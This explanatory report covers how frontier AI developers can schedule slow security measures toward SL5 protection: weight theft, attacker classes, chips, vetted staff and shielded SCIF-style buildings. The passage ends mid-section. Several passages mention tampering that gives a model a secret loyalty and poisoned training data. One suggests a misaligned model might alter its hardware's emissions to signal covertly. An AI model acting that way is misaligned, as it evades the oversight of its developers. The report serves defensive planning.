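# Which security measures AI developers must start years in advance, and in what order

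## Why some protections have to be started years early

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most advanced AI models. Many of the measures they use to keep intruders out are ordinary, such as encryption, software updates and security guards, and they can put most of these in place soon after deciding to. Other protections need a particular kind of building, or a chip with features that no manufacturer yet sells. A developer that starts on these only once it has a model worth stealing will go some years without them.

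### What there is to protect

The most valuable item is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND argued that weights deserve attention first because they contain the product of everything that went into training. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the cost of training but still needs computing power to run the model, which was estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but the stolen file may reveal it.

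A developer also holds research secrets, the methods and know-how that make models better, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. These leak more easily than weights because they are in people's heads and everyday documents as well as on servers. *AI Integrity* (2026) treats the integrity of training as a security aim equal to confidentiality. The developer needs to know that nobody has altered the model without permission or given it a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone else. Unlike theft, successful tampering leaves the developer with a model it cannot trust, and the developer may not know it has happened.

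Nobody can recall stolen weights. The closest parallel is a model whose weights were published on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 contributing experts, points out that no one can withdraw every copy of such a model. A hosting site can take down its own copy, but people who saved the file still have it, and a later fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

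Theft of a model is likely to be worse than publication, since the models that developers keep closed are on average more capable, and a thief faces none of the legal or commercial pressure to use them safely. The built-in safeguards would not stop a thief for long. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of them are in the weights themselves, so anyone who has the file can work on removing them. A company can change a stolen password but can do nothing comparable about a stolen model, so security added after the theft does not protect that model.

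### The public record of thefts

According to RAND, a leading AI model had leaked beyond recovery once, and perhaps twice, by 2024. RAND relied on press reports of leaks involving a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case of model theft as of December 2025, though they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

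No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights appears to have come to light since then, up to early December 2026. There is some doubt about smaller companies because of breaches at Fireworks AI, a start-up that helps other companies run AI models. In November it notified customers of a second break-in within weeks, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a criminal group first took billing information and access credentials. Later in October, intruders entered through an outside cloud provider, reached the company's development machines and accessed datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase could cover model weights, but it does not establish that anyone took any.

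A nearly clean security record is somewhat reassuring about criminals, who usually want to sell what they take, but much less so about states. Most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

People often confuse distillation with theft. In distillation, a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes growing concern among American companies and officials, and suggests that direct attempts may be simple enough to stop, while the purchase of other people's conversations with a model is much harder to catch. RAND lists distillation among the routes to a model's capabilities,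 but the rival never touches the weights, so a shielded building does nothing to prevent it while the model answers customers.

### Attackers and levels of protection

How much security a developer needs depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND study of research secrets, keeps the same attacker classes and reprints the definitions condensed in the table.

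| Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Example | Level that should stop it | A typical measure at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1 | A second proof of identity at login |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2 | Hardware login keys |
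| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | A criminal syndicate, or a disgruntled employee | SL3 | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4 | Confidential computing |
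| OC5 | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network |

A hardware login key is a small device that the user plugs in or taps when logging in, so an attacker can't get in with a stolen password alone. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while it is being processed, even from the machine's operator.

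Most of the slow and expensive measures are needed to defend against OC5 operations. An OC5 operation has about a thousand people with expertise years ahead of anything public, and it draws on infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades. Only a handful of operations qualify. However, OC5 describes an operation rather than a country. The most capable states can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and any of them could decide to escalate to an OC5 operation against a particular AI developer, probably without the developer learning of the decision.

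The levels are cumulative. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It also lists 38 ways to get at model weights, eight of which are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. So a company that moves from guarding against criminals to guarding against states needs kinds of protection it previously had no reason to have, and strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers they are meant to stop, while SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly make that claim about a system. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

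These levels are based on expert judgement, drawn from interviews with about thirty people. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was already sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This complicates planning, because the disputed levels also take the longest to reach.

### Where the years go

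Lead time is the time from deciding on a measure to having it work. Hardware login keys should take most companies weeks, since the company orders the keys, hands them out and changes its login settings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no figure in weeks, but they class the measures of the two lowest levels as security hygiene that most organisations could adopt quickly. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues write that some improvements could come fairly fast, while securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years.

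To retrofit a security measure is to add it to a building, chip or organisation that was designed without it. Giving login keys to an existing workforce is an easy retrofit, because the company carries on much as before. Shielding a data hall already full of running computers is harder, and nobody can add a circuit to a chip that has left the factory. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for the top security level, concentrates on capabilities that "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

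Construction is the most familiar cause of delay. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top security level to require isolated, physically hardened facilities that block stray electronic signals. These need specialised building work, then strict official approval, and possibly coordination with a government. The whole process can take years.

Some of the delay comes from suppliers. Security features inside an AI chip have to be designed in by the chip maker, which works on a cycle of several years. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell developers to approach their suppliers while the chip's architecture can still be changed. A developer that asks later will have to wait for a later generation of chips, however much it can pay.

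Developers also need institutions, which they have to build person by person. A single background check is quick to buy, but the draft standard calls for a programme with five grades of access. The checks range from basic screening to verified interviews with employees and their referees, and monitoring continues after an employee has passed. The developer has to write the rules, find out what the law permits, recruit people who can do the interviews, and then vet the staff. The time this takes can also add to the time spent on construction. Under the draft, only people with the highest grade may enter the most protected areas without an escort, so a company can make only limited use of a finished building until it has vetted people to work there.

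Research differs from the other protections because it may fail. For example, an attacker can tamper with data that a developer will later use for training, and Thiergart and colleagues consider the best available detection methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Their draft would require developers to hold outside data in an isolated staging area and fund research into detection, but they concede that a full solution depends on breakthroughs, and no one can predict how long those will take. Starting early allows more attempts, and perhaps time to find an alternative.

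None of these estimates is much more precise than "years." They come from specialists who know government facilities and the chip industry, not from measuring AI developers that have been through the process. The order of magnitude is probably right, but a plan that depends on the difference between two years and four needs better figures.

### The latest date to start

The basic rule is a subtraction:

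latest start date = date of need − lead time

Suppose a developer will need SL5 protection on 1 January 2029. If a suitable building takes three years, the developer had to start work on it by 1 January 2026. If login keys take one month, the developer can leave them until December 2028.

Nobody knows when these protections will be needed. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, because a model that can do this would be enormously valuable to a rival state. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might be only one or two years from building its own next generation. Both forecasts come from interested parties and could be wrong in either direction. Thiergart and colleagues aim for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to.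 The protections may also be needed before the public has heard of the model, since a company can use it internally long before selling access, and its weights can be stolen as soon as training begins.

Uncertainty of this sort matters most when a measure takes longer to put in place than any warning the developer is likely to get. The developer can leave a quick measure until there is a clear sign of danger, provided that the sign comes a few weeks ahead. But a developer might think, in December 2026, that it will need a new building at some point between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, with every date in that range equally likely. If the building takes three years and work begins now, it will be ready at the end of 2029. Two of the three years in the range will have passed by then, so the chance of being late is two in three. If the developer waits another year for more certainty,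 the building will be late unless the need arises on the very last date in the range.

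## How planners decide what to start first

Planners calculate the start date for a measure by subtracting its lead time from the date it is needed. A developer that wants SL5 also has to choose an order, because it has dozens of measures to put in place with one security team and a limited budget. Of the two most developed proposals, RAND's deals with the weakest attackers first, while the one from the SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, deals first with the measures that take longest.

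### RAND's rule and its exception

RAND generally recommends that a developer have mature, working versions of one security level's controls before it spends on the next, because cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. Later measures also often depend on earlier ones. At SL2, for example, a developer gathers all copies of its weights onto a few monitored systems, and many later protections assume that it has done so. Shielding a building does little to protect the weights if there is a second copy on an ordinary server.

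The exception is a developer that has to move up several security levels within a few years. RAND suggests that it identify the higher-level measures it could not finish in that time and begin them while it is still working on the lower levels. The developer still has to do all the basic work.

The exception probably applies to every leading developer that wants SL5 this decade. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team guessed that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Even if they have gained a full level since then, a company that wants SL5 by the start of 2029 has about two years to climb the last one or two levels, which are the hardest.

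RAND's priorities don't follow a strict level-by-level order. The summary of its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists eight urgent steps, most of which a developer could complete in about a year if it made them a priority. Two of them, cutting the number of people who can reach the weights and setting up an insider threat programme, appear at SL3. But the list also includes confidential computing, an SL4 measure that is harder than the others.

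Nevo and colleagues then name three more advanced efforts that developers should begin soon:

- physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights
- special hardware that stores the weights and lets people use the model without reading them
- completely isolated networks for training and research.

All three involve equipment or networks that most companies don't have, so they fit the exception well.

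### Why the levels don't give a timetable

The exception is necessary because of how RAND built its levels. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They compiled the list of 38 ways to get at model weights from these interviews and published material. They included an attack if they found evidence that someone had carried it out successfully. Without such evidence, they included it if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them reported real cases that remained secret.

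The experts helped score each attack from 1 to 5 for each attacker class. The score roughly represents the chance that a single operation by an attacker of that class could carry out the attack against an average technology company with SL1 protection. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a mathematical average.

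The researchers then generally put each measure into the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the attack it prevents. For example, if OC1 to OC3 attackers score 1 on an attack and OC4 attackers score 3, the measure against it goes into SL4. The researchers adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts, partly to make sure each level had enough backup layers.

A measure's level indicates how capable an attacker has to be before a developer needs the measure, but not how long the measure takes to implement. For example, SL5 includes a rule that nobody may keep a way of recovering lost encryption keys, which is largely a policy decision. It also includes formal verification of key hardware, which means proving mathematically that a design behaves as intended. These two measures have very different lead times, which a planner has to find out separately.

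The scores also describe what attackers could do in 2024. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, wrote in 2025 that he expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). If he is right, some measures that RAND placed at SL4 will become necessary against criminals too, and developers will need them sooner than the levels suggest.

The experts' disagreements are a bigger problem for planning. Their views varied little on ordinary digital attacks, such as those that use stolen passwords or unpatched software, but a great deal on physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, recruited insiders, and data read from stray signals. Those attacks justify many of the slow measures, such as special buildings, trusted suppliers and vetted staff.

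Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting the rate at which data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some considered this extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would most harm a company's productivity and culture.

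RAND also found more agreement about which measures belong in a security level than about which of them are most effective. The interviews therefore give a planner who is short of time no reliable way to pick the most effective half of the list and start only that. But many experts independently agreed on two measures, which makes them fairly safe investments. The first is modern, well-run security infrastructure, which makes other measures easier to add. The second is confidential computing, which the experts considered feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024.

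### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit project that began in March 2025 and is hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The draft standard lists six authors: Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner, and a hardware security lead identified only as Guy. They worked with about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators, and with a smaller group of executives.

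The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, although Thiergart and colleagues note that being listed does not imply endorsement. Three of the people they thank, Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina (formerly of Google DeepMind) and Phil Venables (formerly of Google Cloud), were also among the experts RAND thanked in 2024, so where the two documents agree, they are partly drawing on the same people.

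The draft leaves out measures that developers can add later, so a developer that met all its requirements would still fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say that most controls from existing high-security standards are also necessary. They plan to map these controls in later versions, starting from Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's baseline for cloud systems that hold secret information.

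Most of the draft consists of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many entries have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, one entry restricts who may enter a facility without an escort but lets each organisation choose the required qualification. For that qualification, the draft specifies its highest staff grade, and it adds that two authorised people must be present at all times.

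Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for this format. High-security organisations already use the catalogue and have tested it in practice. A company that follows it can adopt the additions without starting again. Readers can also see exactly what SL5 requires beyond existing practice. The additions cover 43 controls in ten families, such as physical protection and personnel security. The fit is imperfect because the building rules have no direct equivalent in the catalogue and need their own chapter, and poisoned training data has to count as a type of malicious code.

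The format is good for checking compliance but less helpful for scheduling. It groups controls by type and gives no lead times, so a developer learns that chips, buildings and staff all need an early start but not which to start first. Later versions may address this, but none appears to have come out. The web edition, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was updated on 4 June 2026 and is still version 0.1.

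The most useful planning rule comes from the Task Force's goal of switching on SL5 within six months. Anything that takes longer than that has to happen before a developer decides to switch it on, and anything quicker can wait until afterward. This often splits a measure into two parts. For example, a developer can build a secure facility and get it approved in advance, then move its most valuable model in only when it decides the model needs that protection.

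Two Institute for Security and Technology pages describing the project give different lengths for this window. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months, while *Lisa Thiergart*, a staff profile, gives one to three. Neither page is dated, so it is unclear whether the goal has become more or less ambitious. The difference affects what a developer must do in advance. If vetting an employee takes four months, a developer with a six-month window can start after the decision, but one with a three-month window must start before it.

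### How long SL5 takes

Discussions of SL5 repeatedly cite a figure of five years. In his 2024 talk, Ladish said that, according to an interim report RAND published in 2023, some of the necessary research and development might take that long. He added that he did not know whether this was right and hoped it wasn't.

RAND's final report is the firmer source, and it words the estimate differently. Nevo and colleagues write that developing, implementing and deploying the critical measures "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". Five years is an example here, not an upper limit, and it covers implementation and deployment as well as research. The trade publication SecurityWeek repeated the figure in *AI Weights* (2024). All three sources rely on one rough estimate, and the RAND report does not include a calculation behind it.

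When RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, the main obstacle was that some of the necessary products did not exist yet. RAND believed that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that several SL5 measures still had to be developed. But it deliberately left out measures that required novel research, and Ladish thought that the problem needed no new fundamental science. This is somewhat encouraging, because more money and engineers can usually speed up development but may do little for a scientific problem that nobody knows how to solve.

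The outlook had changed little by 2025. Nevo wrote that if US national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to do it. He proposed a government-led push over two to three years. For buildings, this would start with a feasibility study, followed by small prototypes that could run models but not train them, and then full-scale construction costing tens of billions of dollars. These steps probably wouldn't all fit into two or three years if each had to wait for the results of the one before.

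The Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029, but its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks that without a change of course SL5 will probably arrive only after AI research has become automated. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers. In August 2026 RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design strategy for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models. Both are useful preparation for full-scale construction but cannot replace it.

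Counting five years from RAND's 2024 report also gives 2029, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems. The work would have had to start in 2024, and RAND doubted that developers would do it without outside pressure. The two groups also define SL5 differently. RAND's version covers theft, and RAND hoped to extend protection to models that serve customers online. The Task Force's version is harder to meet because it also covers tampering and disruption, but easier because it applies only to models that the developer uses internally, on a network with no outside connection.

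### How the threat changes the order

All 38 attacks on RAND's list help someone obtain the weights. RAND left out the poisoning of training data because it is unlikely to be part of a theft. A planner who worries only about theft can make use of the size of the weights, which run to terabytes for a frontier model. If the hardware limits outgoing data to a low enough rate, even a thief who has broken in undetected can't get the file out in a reasonable time. This planner would begin with a cap on outgoing data, an isolated network, and hardware that holds the weights securely, which are the three advanced efforts that Nevo and colleagues recommend.

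A planner who also fears sabotage has to control what enters the system, including training data, software and chips, because a cap on outgoing data doesn't stop a few poisoned documents from coming in. These controls have to start earlier than protections against theft. Weights become worth stealing once the model is valuable, but an attacker can tamper with data when the developer collects it and with chips during manufacturing. A developer that will train a critical model in 2028 on data gathered in 2026 needs some protection in place in 2026.

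Besides funding research into detecting poisoned data, this planner should start keeping records early. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to record which version of a detector screened each piece of data, so that they can rescan the data when detectors improve. Keeping these records takes little effort at the time, but reconstructing them later would be hard.

A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, is already inside the secure network, and vetting staff doesn't protect against it. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a type of insider. They expect defences against states to overlap substantially with defences against misaligned models, but this version of their draft has no measures specific to misaligned models. The possibility of misalignment still affects some of the requirements. For example, they suggest that an advanced model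 might alter the electromagnetic signals from its own hardware to communicate covertly, which strengthens the case for shielding the computers.

For this threat, the date of need is the day the developer first lets the model do substantial work on its internal systems. That could be before any foreign state takes an interest. A planner who takes the possibility seriously would therefore start work on limiting the model's access and monitoring its actions before some protections against outsiders.

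Adding research secrets lengthens the list again, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain them.

A developer therefore has to decide which threats it is defending against before it starts on the slow measures, especially buildings. The draft standard uses only some of the US government's rules for secure facilities. Which ones apply depends on whether the developer is mainly guarding against the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage, misaligned models and the theft of research. A developer that designs for theft alone and changes its mind after construction may have to retrofit the building. But designing for every threat could delay protection against the most likely one. Isolated networks and chips that run only approved software are good candidates to start early because they help in every case.

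### A schedule worked backwards from 2029

Suppose a developer will need SL5 on 1 January 2029. Neither RAND nor the Task Force gives lead times for individual measures, so the figures here are illustrative. The developer needs the last six months to install and test equipment in the finished building, which matches the Task Force's six-month window. The chips, building and vetted staff must therefore be ready by 1 July 2028.

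The chips take 36 months from the first discussions with the manufacturer to delivery. The building takes 30 months from design to approval. The staff programme takes 18 months, including the time to write the rules, recruit vetters, and clear enough employees to run the facility.

| Item | Assumed lead time | Latest start if the need is 1 January 2029 | Latest start if the need is 1 January 2028 | Ready if work starts on 1 January 2027 |
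|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with the required security features | 36 months | 1 July 2025 | 1 July 2024 | 1 January 2030 |
| Secure building | 30 months | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2025 | 1 July 2029 |
| Vetted staff | 18 months | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2028 |

A developer that has started none of this work by early December 2026 is 17 months late in starting on the chips and 11 months late on the building. Only the staff programme can still start on time, with less than a month to spare. If the developer starts all three on 1 January 2027, the chips arrive last, at the beginning of 2030. Installation and testing take another six months, so SL5 is ready on 1 July 2030, 18 months late.

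In this example the chips determine the finishing date. The building would be ready six months before them, so paying builders to work faster wouldn't bring that date forward unless the chips also came sooner. The staff would be ready 18 months before the chips, but starting vetting immediately still makes sense because vetted staff also make the developer's existing systems safer.

The developer may be able to shorten the wait for chips. If another customer asked the manufacturer for the same features in 2025, a coming design could already include them. Alternatively, the developer could use chips already on sale and compensate for their weaknesses with tight software restrictions, if that gives enough protection. SL5 would then be ready when the building is, on 1 January 2030, a year late.

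Converting an existing facility might save more time, and Nevo recommends assessing government and commercial sites. He also suggests that prototypes could serve as emergency facilities for models that turn out after training to need much stronger protection.

Suppose the need comes a year earlier, on 1 January 2028. Every latest start date also falls a year earlier, so the staff programme is now 11 months late too. The order of urgency doesn't change. The work still finishes on 1 July 2030, because that date depends on when it begins, but the period without adequate protection grows from 18 months to 30. Temporary measures therefore become much more valuable, particularly the urgent steps that RAND thought feasible within about a year. These would not stop a top-priority state operation, but they would make theft harder for other attackers in the meantime. The developer could also delay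 training the model or restrict its use.

Ignoring RAND's exception would cause a far longer delay than any of these differences. Suppose SL3 takes one year and SL4 takes another two. A developer that finished each level before starting the next would first talk to a chip manufacturer about SL5 in January 2030 and reach SL5 in July 2033, three years later than if it had started the slow items in parallel.

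Planners can also use the schedule to decide which estimates to improve. If the chips took six months longer than assumed, SL5 would be six months later, whereas the staff programme could take twice as long without changing the finishing date. A planner should therefore talk to chip manufacturers first, at least to replace the 36-month estimate with a realistic one.

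## Secure buildings for AI data centres

The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which range from single rooms to whole buildings. The government's construction rules for SCIFs, ICD 705, cover walls, doors, alarms and stray electronic signals. The building chapter of the SL5 draft standard adapts these rules to AI, with the developer's protected models and secrets in place of classified information.

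### What the draft standard requires

Thiergart and colleagues use the term Red Zone for any area that may hold or process protected information. Every device that can reach this information over the network has to be in a Red Zone, including the computers in a remote office. A developer that builds a secure data centre therefore also needs secure offices for the people who use it.

Outer layers of security come first, such as a perimeter fence, controlled entry to the building and guarded areas around the Red Zone. They make it more likely that someone will notice intruders before they reach the protected area. They can also make construction easier. The US Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) sets criteria for military SCIFs and similar facilities. Within the United States, a room where staff leave secret material in the open needs only standard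 walls if it has outer layers of security. Without those layers, the walls must be reinforced with metal mesh or plywood.

The walls, floor and ceiling of the Red Zone must form a continuous barrier that also stops people outside from overhearing conversations. The draft bans windows unless safety codes require them, in which case they must not open and must have shielding. Pipes, ducts and cables must not leave gaps where they pass through the barrier. Each entrance has two interlocking doors with a small space between them, so that an intruder can't slip in behind an employee.

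Sensors cover every entry point, and motion detectors cover the inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock secret material in approved containers when they leave, or within five minutes if the material stays out. A data centre can't lock its running servers in containers, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply. A developer that chooses a remote site for its cheap power will probably have to station its own guards there.

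Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are also forbidden in Red Zones. Staff have to connect all equipment by cable and remove or disable any wireless parts.

Traffic from a weight enclave that leaves the Red Zone has to travel through hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. Government SCIFs need such conduit only for unencrypted traffic, and the Department of Defense advises designers to avoid it where possible because of the inspections it requires. It is therefore simpler to put the systems that share an enclave's data inside one perimeter.

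### Stray signals and shielded racks

Computers give off faint radio waves and cause small fluctuations in their power supply. An attacker with sensitive equipment may be able to work out some of the data from these signals. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of such leaks.

The draft requires radio shielding around the Red Zone and dedicated power equipment, so that nobody can learn about the computations by monitoring the power lines. The Department of Defense tells designers to put sensitive equipment on a separate power feed from lighting and air conditioning. Power-line filters may also be necessary, although backup power equipment inside the perimeter sometimes makes them redundant.

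Within weight enclaves, the racks that process protected models need a second layer of shielding. The draft sets this at 100 decibels (dB) for frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. Decibels express a ratio on a logarithmic scale:

shielding in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (power without the shield ÷ power with the shield)

A 100 dB shield lets through one ten-billionth of the power. It reduces the electric field by a factor of 100,000, because power is proportional to the square of the field. Every 10 dB changes the power by a factor of ten, so a 60 dB shield lets through 10,000 times as much power as a 100 dB shield.

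The draft takes its 100 dB figure from the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), where it applies to the power-line filters over this range. A separate curve sets the requirement for the enclosure itself, so a developer should check that curve before ordering racks. Thiergart and colleagues have also left open whether racks need to meet the full specification or a reduced version.

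Either version would be demanding. Under the NSA specification, testers measure around doors, ducts, filters and joints, and take at least one reading for every 180 square feet of surface. The lowest reading counts as the overall result, so one bad seam can make the whole enclosure fail.

A developer can't get 100 dB of radio-frequency shielding by following ICD 705 alone. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, the ICD 705 wall has a layer of foil between sheets of plasterboard, with only a few inches of foil turned in at the floor and ceiling. A 100 dB room needs a metal enclosure shielded on all six sides, with special doors, filters on the wiring and treated openings for pipes and air.

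*SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* (In Compliance Magazine) compares measurements from one facility of each type. The average difference was at least 55 dB, or a factor of about 300,000 in power, and the largest was 80 dB. The ICD 705 facility had several improvements over the usual design, including shielded doors and power filters. But it also had windows, and its target was only 10 to 30 dB, so the difference reflects different goals as well as different methods.

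A large site may need less shielding. The Department of Defense says that facilities on US military bases normally need only to separate secret equipment from ordinary equipment, because an eavesdropper can't easily get close. Buildings that are off base, or that share a wall with an outside organisation, may need more protection. An AI developer that owned enough empty land could perhaps rely partly on distance too. But distance may be less reliable if an advanced model can communicate covertly by altering the signals that the equipment emits.

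### Why retrofits are expensive

Ordinary building work damages shielding. The screws that hold the outer sheet of plasterboard pierce the foil behind it. Ceilings are damaged more because they support pipes, ducts and electrical equipment, often on threaded rods. In Compliance Magazine estimates that these rods can make hundreds or even thousands of holes in a shielded ceiling. Unlike shielding specialists, most plumbers and air-conditioning contractors do not know how to treat these holes.

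To shield all six sides of a data hall that is already running, builders would have to take down whatever hangs from the ceiling and clear the racks to reach the floor. They would then have to join the floor, wall and ceiling shielding without gaps. The developer could not use the hall during this work.

Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) predicted that some existing SCIFs would have to be demolished back to the building's shell to meet stricter radio rules. Ordinary data centres start with fewer of the necessary features, so converting one could be at least as disruptive.

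Secure doors cost money and take up extra space. *In Compliance Magazine* found no door on the market that provided both the soundproofing required for a SCIF and the shielding required by the NSA specification, so builders have to install two doors, either in a vestibule or in an enlarged frame. Fitting a high-security lock to a shielded door usually means taking the lock apart, which voids its security rating.

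The Department of Defense has planners decide on security requirements and budget for them before detailed design begins. These requirements include TEMPEST measures, which keep equipment from leaking information through the signals it gives off. A government specialist reviews the expected risk of such leaks early to avoid costly changes. The accrediting official, who decides whether the finished facility may operate, must approve a security plan for the building work before the department can award a construction contract.

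The same criteria require US companies with American staff to design and build SCIFs in the United States, unless the accrediting official accepts other safeguards. A developer can't retroactively control who had access to a building site, and inspecting the finished building for hidden devices may mean opening the walls. A cheaper precaution is to photograph shielding, insulation and wall openings before the next layer covers them, as the Department of Defense recommends.

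| Feature | When to settle it | What a late change involves |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from neighbours | When buying the site | Buying more land or moving |
| Trusted builders | Before awarding the contract | Inspecting finished work, with no way to undo past access |
| Shielding on six sides | During design | Emptying the hall and stripping its surfaces |
| Routes for pipes, ducts and cables | During design | Moving them or treating each opening |
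| Double-door entrances | During design | Rebuilding walls and finding floor space |
| Separate power feed | During design | Installing new electrical equipment, probably with a shutdown |
| Shielded racks | When ordering equipment, after planning space, power and cooling | Replacing racks and possibly the systems that serve them |
| Alarms | Before construction ends | Adding sensors and wiring, with care around the shielding |
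| Ban on wireless devices | Before secure work begins | Removing or replacing equipment |

A developer can order shielded racks after the building is finished, but it needs to plan for them early to keep that option. The hall needs enough room and floor strength to hold the racks, which still have to let in power and cooling without letting signals out.

### How long it takes to build and approve a facility

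No AI developer appears to have built an SL5 data centre, so the most relevant timelines come from defence contractors. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts accreditation, the government's formal approval of a SCIF, at six to 18 months for most facilities. This excludes planning and construction, and the consultancy says construction through accreditation can take several years. Area Development estimated 12 to 18 months for accreditation and suggested that new rules could double that time.

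Bryan Construction's *Secure Facilities and SCIFs* gives a range of 18 to 24 months for permission, design and construction of a new aerospace facility. The table adds these ranges together.

| Case | Permission, design and construction | Accreditation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation at Plante Moran's figures | 18–24 months | 6–18 months | 24–42 months |
| Accreditation at Area Development's doubled figures | 18–24 months | 24–36 months | 42–60 months |

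The schedule for 2029 assumes 30 months for the building, which falls within the first range. Accreditation includes design reviews, so the totals may be too high if reviewers start work during construction. But they may be too low for an AI data centre, which needs far more power and cooling than an office. The figures come from a consultancy, a builder and a trade magazine, and the consultancy and the builder have services to sell.

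Official statistics would be better, but they seem to be scarce. A draft amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have required a report on how long SCIF accreditation takes on average and what causes delays.

AI developers might avoid the government's queue because the draft standard lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager approve the company's own facility. This could save months, but Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private approval provides meaningful assurance. Either official would be under pressure to approve a building on which the company had already spent a great deal.

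Developers can't get government accreditation just by requesting it. Military SCIF projects begin with a sponsor, who must show a clear need for the facility that no existing one can meet. A developer without classified government work may have no sponsor. If it wants accreditation, it should look for a sponsor before designing the building, so that the accrediting official can comment while changes are still cheap.

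Congress and the defence department are trying to speed up the construction of secure facilities. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6326* (2025), as introduced, would require a plan for commercial SCIFs that considers standard building designs and allows security planning, construction and computer installation to overlap. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has announced a network of rapidly deployable secure facilities for its suppliers. Similar facilities could serve as secure offices for an AI developer, but they wouldn't provide the power and cooling that a large data centre needs.

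### The data centre as a factory

The draft standard allows for a fairly flexible data centre, where staff can train, modify, study and run models. Steve Comer of RAND and security consultant William Young propose a much more restricted one in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a presentation at an MIT workshop in March.

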